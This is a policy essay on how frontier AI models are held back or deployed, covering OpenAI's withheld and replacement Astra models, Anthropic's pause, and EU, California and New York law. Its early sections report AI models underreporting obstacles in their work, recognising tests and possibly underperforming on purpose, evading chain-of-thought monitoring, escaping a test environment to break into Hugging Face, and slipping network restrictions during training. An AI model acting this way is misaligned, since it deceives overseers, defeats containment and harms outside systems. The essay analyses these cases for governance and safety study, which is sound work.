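Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 with restricted initial access. A restricted launch is not evidence on its own that a model has crossed a risk threshold, because companies also restrict access to find faults or manage demand.

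### The model OpenAI held back, and its replacement

In late September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company held the model back because it was not as good as OpenAI wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done.

It is unclear whether any preset threshold required this. OpenAI did not say that GPT-6.1 Astra had reached a new level of capability. Its framework does call for safeguards against misaligned models at the High and Critical levels, and one acceptable argument is that the model reliably follows instructions. Staff must also set an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard. GPT-6.1 Astra may have failed to meet such a threshold, but OpenAI has not published one. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says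 only that the company holds back models when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

The decision counts in favour of further scrutiny because the fault was in the model's behaviour, and a rule based only on a new level of cyber capability could have missed it. However, when no published limit governs the decision, a company can also release a model without showing that it has fixed the problem.

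GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, about seven weeks later. According to passages thezvi quotes from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), it behaved much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. A similar problem was one of the reasons for holding back its predecessor, GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra may still have been much better than GPT-6.1 Astra on this point, but nobody outside the company can check without a published pass mark and both models' scores.

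The new model also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring. It was Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology. It was also the first model OpenAI had released that was High in self-improvement, which roughly means that it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer would have in 2024. The framework's specific response to High self-improvement is tighter security, and OpenAI also expanded its monitoring for misalignment.

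The tests used to judge whether GPT-6.2 Astra was below the Critical level in biology gave conflicting results. OpenAI's own tests showed little progress since GPT-6 Astra, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. thezvi guesses that the model recognised some tests and underperformed on purpose. Under OpenAI's framework, if a model does this, staff should either find a way to draw out its full ability or use a cautious upper estimate of it.

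### When the test itself causes the harm

A model can do damage before anyone decides whether to deploy it. In July 2026, OpenAI was running an evaluation called ExploitGym, in which AI agents try to exploit software flaws. Some agents broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be finding out how the evaluation scored them.

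The conditions that make tests of dangerous capabilities informative also make them risky. Under OpenAI's framework, evaluators should estimate the most that a determined attacker could get out of a model, so they use a version that almost never refuses, give it the best available tools, and run it at its most capable settings. A cyber evaluation may need a model that can carry out attacks and won't refuse to, before anyone knows how capable it is.

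The version of a model that users get can be safer than the version being tested. OpenAI concluded from later testing that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the breach. Its internal monitoring had focused on staff use and major training runs, and did not cover every run in which a model could use tools.

The earlier calculation of when to test left out the chance that a dangerous model escapes during the test. If an escape would do as much harm as deployment, and the losses and the 90%/80% test stay the same, a model with a 1% chance of being dangerous is still worth testing unless the chance of escape is above about 60%. If the model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, withholding it without testing is better once the chance of escape is above about 3%. An escape would often do less harm than a full release, which would raise both figures, but a model that is more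 likely to be dangerous would still need better containment before evaluators run it.

A rule that governs only deployment would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because the harm happened during an evaluation. It could even make such harm more likely if a developer responded by running more dangerous tests without better containment. A requirement for further scrutiny carries the same risk, because when a regulator orders another round of cyber tests, someone has to run the model again with its refusals switched off.

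The rule therefore also has to cover testing and training. It has to require containment before developers run a dangerous test, so they would need to forecast the model's abilities from smaller versions, earlier stages of training or the amount of compute. OpenAI's framework partly does this by requiring extra safeguards for models that OpenAI expects to reach its Critical threshold.

Tests can still be useful when a model is contained. Irregular tested Astra without access to the public internet, and the model still found serious, previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But containment can fail. On 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its defences, a model in training used a configuration error to get past network restrictions and gain limited access to the internet. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable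 models for 11 days. OpenAI has since built a system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a command.

OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and proposes requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. The company calls full safety cases an aspiration and was still working on a framework for them in September.

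Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all disclosed cases since July in which models under test did things their developers had not planned or had forbidden, including some intrusions into websites.

### Pauses that no threshold required

In November 2026, nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic voluntarily slowed down. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that it had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, the pause applied to some frontier models and would last until Anthropic could better detect and prevent misuse. The company also delayed the initial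 training of its next models by six weeks and said it might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no security incident had prompted the delay. He presented it as a choice made in a fiercely competitive market and did not tie it to a model reaching a threshold. A company may therefore pause without a firm duty to do so, which weakens the claim that only a ban can make developers stop. But the people who choose a voluntary pause can also end it whenever they like, and nobody outside the company can check whether it has met the standard of being "satisfied with our progress".

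Amodei seems to accept part of this objection. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the risk from AI depends heavily on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. He wants legally enforceable rules for the whole industry, including a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help to improve future ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that even Anthropic's best practices are badly inadequate, and that by racing to stay at the frontier the company encourages others to race.

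OpenAI made a proposal within hours of Amodei's essay. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass an agreed capability level. This is another conditional ban, but the same thresholds would apply to all developers, which would remove some of the competitive pressure that Anthropic gave as a reason for dropping its promise.

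OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity is easy to calculate but is a very indirect measure of harm. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that it is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much better at finding security flaws while its perplexity hardly changed. OpenAI has published its own models' scores, but they come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. It has not settled who would enforce the thresholds.

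## What do laws require before a risky model may be deployed?

Laws on frontier AI mostly leave the first decision about a risky model to its developer. In the EU, developers that follow the official code of practice may release a model only if they have judged its risk acceptable, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to intervene afterwards. In the United States, the California and New York legislatures passed bills to ban deploying models that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. California's governor vetoed that state's bill, and New York repealed its ban about three months after its governor signed it. The remaining state laws rely on publication and reporting.

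### How a developer decides under the EU code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. On 10 July 2025, the European Commission released a voluntary code of practice that describes one way to comply. Companies that do not sign it must comply in another way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the code's chapter on safety and security the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

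Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer identifies a model's systemic risks before releasing it and writes scenarios of how each could lead to harm. The developer then tests the model, gathers other evidence, and estimates how probable and how severe each harm is. These estimates can be ranges, with probability in percentages and severity in euros, or labels such as "unlikely" and "high" impact.

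Next, the developer compares the results with acceptance criteria that it wrote itself. For the main risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. It may add risk estimates to these definitions. It must also explain why its tiers keep the risk acceptable. Koessler and colleagues similarly propose using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, but here the developer chooses how much risk is acceptable and need not express it as a number.

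The code also requires a safety margin. The margin should account for the sources of error mentioned earlier and for how accurate similar assessments have been, although there is almost no such record for catastrophic AI risks. The margin only has to be "appropriate", so a developer could choose one far smaller than the engineers' margin described earlier. The developer must give details of the margin in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, so officials can see how large it is.

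If the developer finds the risk unacceptable, or can foresee that it soon will be, it must reduce the risk before going further. This can mean holding the model back, restricting access to it, or recalling it. The developer then adds safeguards and repeats the whole assessment. This conditional ban covers development and internal use as well as release. The code also requires further scrutiny during training, when developers must run lighter tests at set points and look more closely if the results are worrying.

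The main weakness is that the same company estimates the risk, sets the limit and decides whether the model is over it. The code requires the company to state whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision to proceed, but the company can answer that they do not.

Independent evaluators have stronger rights once a model is on the market. The developer must give enough of them free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. The developer normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. But this part of the code helps catch a bad decision only after release, when people may already be misusing the model.

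### When the European Commission can step in

A developer that follows the code must complete its report to the AI Office before releasing the model. In the report, the developer explains why the risk is acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold. The developer does not need the AI Office's approval, so it can release the model even if officials have not had time to read the report.

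The Commission has to act to stop a model. It can demand documents under the European Commission's *Article 91*, and it can evaluate the model itself. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can then request that the developer reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it under Article 101 of the Act up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

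The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to add safeguards, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the case. A dispute over a model above the threshold could therefore end in a conditional agreement instead of a recall.

Under Article 93, the Commission can request safeguards if its evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The article does not repeat this condition for a restriction or recall, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the article requires less evidence for the harsher measure, though the Commission would probably struggle to defend a recall in court without a similar level of concern.

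These powers apply from 2 August 2026, according to the European Union's *Article 93*, so by December the Commission had held them for four months. How well they work will depend partly on staffing. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 developers, and they warned that hundreds of models could pass the Act's compute threshold within a few years. If the threshold stays the same, officials may have to divide their attention among many models far from the frontier.

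### California's SB 1047

California's legislature passed the first of the two American bans in 2024. The bill, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. "Critical harm" included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from conduct by a model that would be a crime if a human did it.

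The bill combined scrutiny with a ban. It required developers, before releasing a model, to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or enabling critical harm, to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, the bill barred them from releasing the model or using it for anything except training and evaluation. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year, and a senior executive would have signed a yearly statement to the state's attorney general.

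The exception for training and evaluation would have left a gap, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were taking part in an evaluation. The bill partly covered this by requiring developers, before training began, to secure the model and make sure they could shut it down completely.

Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected mainly to using cost and computing power to decide which models to regulate. He argued that a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous as a large one, while the large one would face stringent standards even for basic tasks. He also wanted rules based on more evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

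Newsom was right that the bill would not have covered a dangerous small model. His other complaint is weaker, because computing power and cost only determined which models a developer had to assess. The bill barred release only if the particular model posed an "unreasonable risk", so a developer could still have released a large but harmless one. Newsom did not object to that test, and he agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. The veto is therefore poor evidence that such a ban is unworkable.

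### New York passes a ban and repeals it

The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed on 12 June 2025, barred large developers from releasing any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025). The act defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused by a weapon of mass destruction or by a model committing a serious crime without meaningful human involvement.

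A harm caused by another person, such as a terrorist who used the model, would count against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was foreseeable, and reasonable precautions could have prevented or reduced the harm.

The developer would have estimated the risk first, but a court could have overruled that estimate. The attorney general could have sought penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones. The attorney general could also have asked for an injunction keeping the model off the market, which would have mattered more than the fine for the most valuable models.

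Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, but only after the legislature agreed to amend it. In her approval message, quoted in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), she complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". On 27 March 2026, she signed amendments that repealed the entire article and replaced it. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the amendments removed the deployment ban. The original act was due to take effect 90 days after it became law, so the ban could have been in force for a few weeks at most.

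The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 did not require a yearly independent audit, although Cooley, a law firm, also lists one among the requirements the amendments removed. The removal of the ban was therefore the larger loss.

Hochul may have had reasons beyond the one she stated. Before the signing, Lapowsky reported in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* that Hochul wanted to replace the bill with the text of California's newer and milder law. A group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had spent more than $300,000 that year opposing AI regulation in New York. A political fund financed by the same firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had just launched an ad against the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores. One of Lapowsky's anonymous sources guessed that the fund had scared the governor.

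Hochul's spokesperson denied that donations affect her decisions. The money came from both sides, since Bores had recently held a fundraiser that raised $250,000 for Hochul's campaign. President Trump was also preparing an order against state AI laws, which gave New York a reason not to go further than California. The evidence shows that the ban had powerful opponents, but not which pressure was decisive.

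### What the remaining state laws require

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. They are very similar. Both place their main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. Both address "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

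These developers must publish a safety framework that describes their thresholds, safeguards and use of outside evaluators. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, SB 53 sets no particular standards and requires developers only to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Illinois's SB 315 also relies on disclosure and auditing instead of a ban on deployment.

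In Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, lawyer Michael Atleson called New York's original duties to add safeguards and hold back unsafe models "fundamentally different" from a duty to describe risks. Lapowsky similarly said the governor's proposal would not stop a company from releasing a model that had failed its own safety tests.

The final law may stop such a release in one situation, when the developer's own framework forbids it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer to comply with its framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it does not. Suppose a company promises in its framework not to deploy a model with an estimate above 0.1 percentage points. If it then deploys one at 0.3, it has broken the law.

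But the penalty is small, at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even the smallest company with these duties takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours. The section on violations also no longer mentions injunctions. A company that expected a model to earn hundreds of millions of dollars could treat the penalty as a minor expense, though it would also have to consider damage to its reputation.

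A company can also change the framework without anyone's permission, and then has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. On a literal reading, it could relax a limit, release a model the next day and publish the change several weeks later. Legal liability also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a numerical limit is easy to break, while it would be hard to prove that a company had failed to "sufficiently minimize" a risk.

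Both states also restrict misleading claims about catastrophic risk. New York exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. The rule could apply to a company that reported 0.08 points after its own analysts had given it an estimate of 0.3. It would probably not apply if the analysts had reached the lower figure through five small reductions, each defensible on its own, as in the earlier example.

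New York's law handles marginal risk better than some companies' frameworks do. It lets a developer disregard the risk from public information only if that information is available from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model). A developer therefore cannot excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a rival's model gives the same one, which limits the risk creep described earlier.

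The amended law still forbids deployment in one case. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts but nothing about the model's risk, so it gives officials no reason to refuse a dangerous model.

Reporting could eventually make risk estimates better, because regulators would see problems that companies now keep to themselves. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and California gives them 15 days. But most kinds of incident now count in New York only if somebody has been hurt or a catastrophic risk has caused actual harm. The original bill also covered events that only showed an increased risk, such as the theft of a model's weights or a model acting without a user's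 request. The Hugging Face breach would probably have qualified under that wording, but now it might qualify only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get round its controls and this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Regulators will therefore receive fewer reports of the near misses that analysts need to estimate risk.

The table compares the EU's rules with the state bills and laws.

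| Instrument | Who estimates the risk | What triggers the duty | Is deployment barred? | Who can overrule the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code and AI Act | Developer | Planned release of a model with systemic risk | Yes, while the developer judges the risk unacceptable | European Commission |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developer, with yearly audits of compliance | Planned release or use of a covered model | Yes, if the risk is unreasonable | Attorney general, through the courts |
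| RAISE Act as passed (repealed) | Developer | Planned deployment of a frontier model | Yes, if the risk is unreasonable | Attorney general, through the courts |
| RAISE Act as amended | Developer | Deployment of a new frontier model | Not because of risk, unless the developer's own framework forbids it | Nobody before release; the attorney general can seek penalties |
| SB 53 | Developer | Deployment of a new frontier model | No general ban | Nobody before release; the attorney general can seek penalties |

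### Federal proposals and the threat to state laws

Some federal proposals, including the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would make evaluation a condition of deployment. The effect of any such requirement depends on whether developers have to pass the evaluation or only take part in it. If they have to pass, the evaluation works like a licence, and somebody has to set the pass mark.

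The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it gives no official the legal power to hold back a model. Federal policy has also threatened the state laws. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes an executive order that directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". The White House has also called for federal law to override state rules on AI development. The firm thinks the New York and California laws could be prime targets. If Congress overrode them without replacing them, developers' frameworks would again be voluntary in the United States.

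### Can anyone apply an "unreasonable risk" test?

The main objection to the two American bans is that a developer could not know in advance whether it was breaking the law. JD Supra noted that the original RAISE Act would leave the meaning of "unreasonable risk" to later regulation or litigation. A developer could not learn from the act whether an estimate of 0.3 percentage points was too high. A cautious company might then hold back a safe model, while a bolder one might release a dangerous model and risk losing in court.

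Defenders reply that the law already relies on such standards. thezvi points out in *Guide to SB 1047* that reasonable care is the default standard in common law, and that the bill did not require developers to prove anything or to prevent every harm. Drivers, doctors and manufacturers must all take reasonable care, although no statute lists everything this involves.

American courts sometimes decide what is reasonable by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent, a test that Judge Learned Hand expressed as a formula in 1947. If a $5 million safeguard would reduce the chance of a $1 billion catastrophe by one percentage point, its expected benefit would be $10 million, and a developer that left it out would be negligent. If it would reduce the chance by only a tenth of a percentage point, the benefit would be $1 million, and the developer could reasonably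 omit it.

The formula needs the same kind of risk estimate as a numerical threshold. If the one-point reduction could be wrong by a factor of 12 in either direction, the expected benefit is anywhere from about $0.8 million to $120 million, and the developer cannot tell whether it must buy the safeguard. Courts usually avoid much of this problem because they judge negligence after an accident, when they know what went wrong and can compare the defendant's conduct with past cases and normal industry practice. A deployment ban has to apply before any accident, and frontier AI has few past cases to consult.

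The reply also works better for the bills' "reasonable care" standard than for their "unreasonable risk" standard. Reasonable care concerns the developer's conduct, such as whether it ran suitable tests and fixed the faults it found, while unreasonable risk concerns the danger that remains. A developer could take every sensible precaution and still have a model too dangerous to release. A ban is most useful in that case, but experience with negligence gives the developer less help in predicting whether the ban applies.

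In deciding whether a risk was unreasonable, a court might well consider the model's benefits and whether a safer version was available. Neither bill therefore imposed a strict ban as defined here. Both would have forbidden deployment above a limit, but a judge might have had to decide later where that limit lay, making it hard for developers to predict whether they could legally deploy a model.

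The objection is a better reason to make the legal test more specific than to abandon it. A regulator could publish the tests a model has to pass and the safeguards that would normally be sufficient, and update both as evidence improved. SB 1047 partly addressed the objection by requiring each developer to write its safety protocol so that an outsider could readily check whether the developer had followed it. New York's original act gave no agency the power to write detailed rules. The amended act gives the Department of Financial Services broad power to do so, but it no longer contains the ban that most needed such rules.
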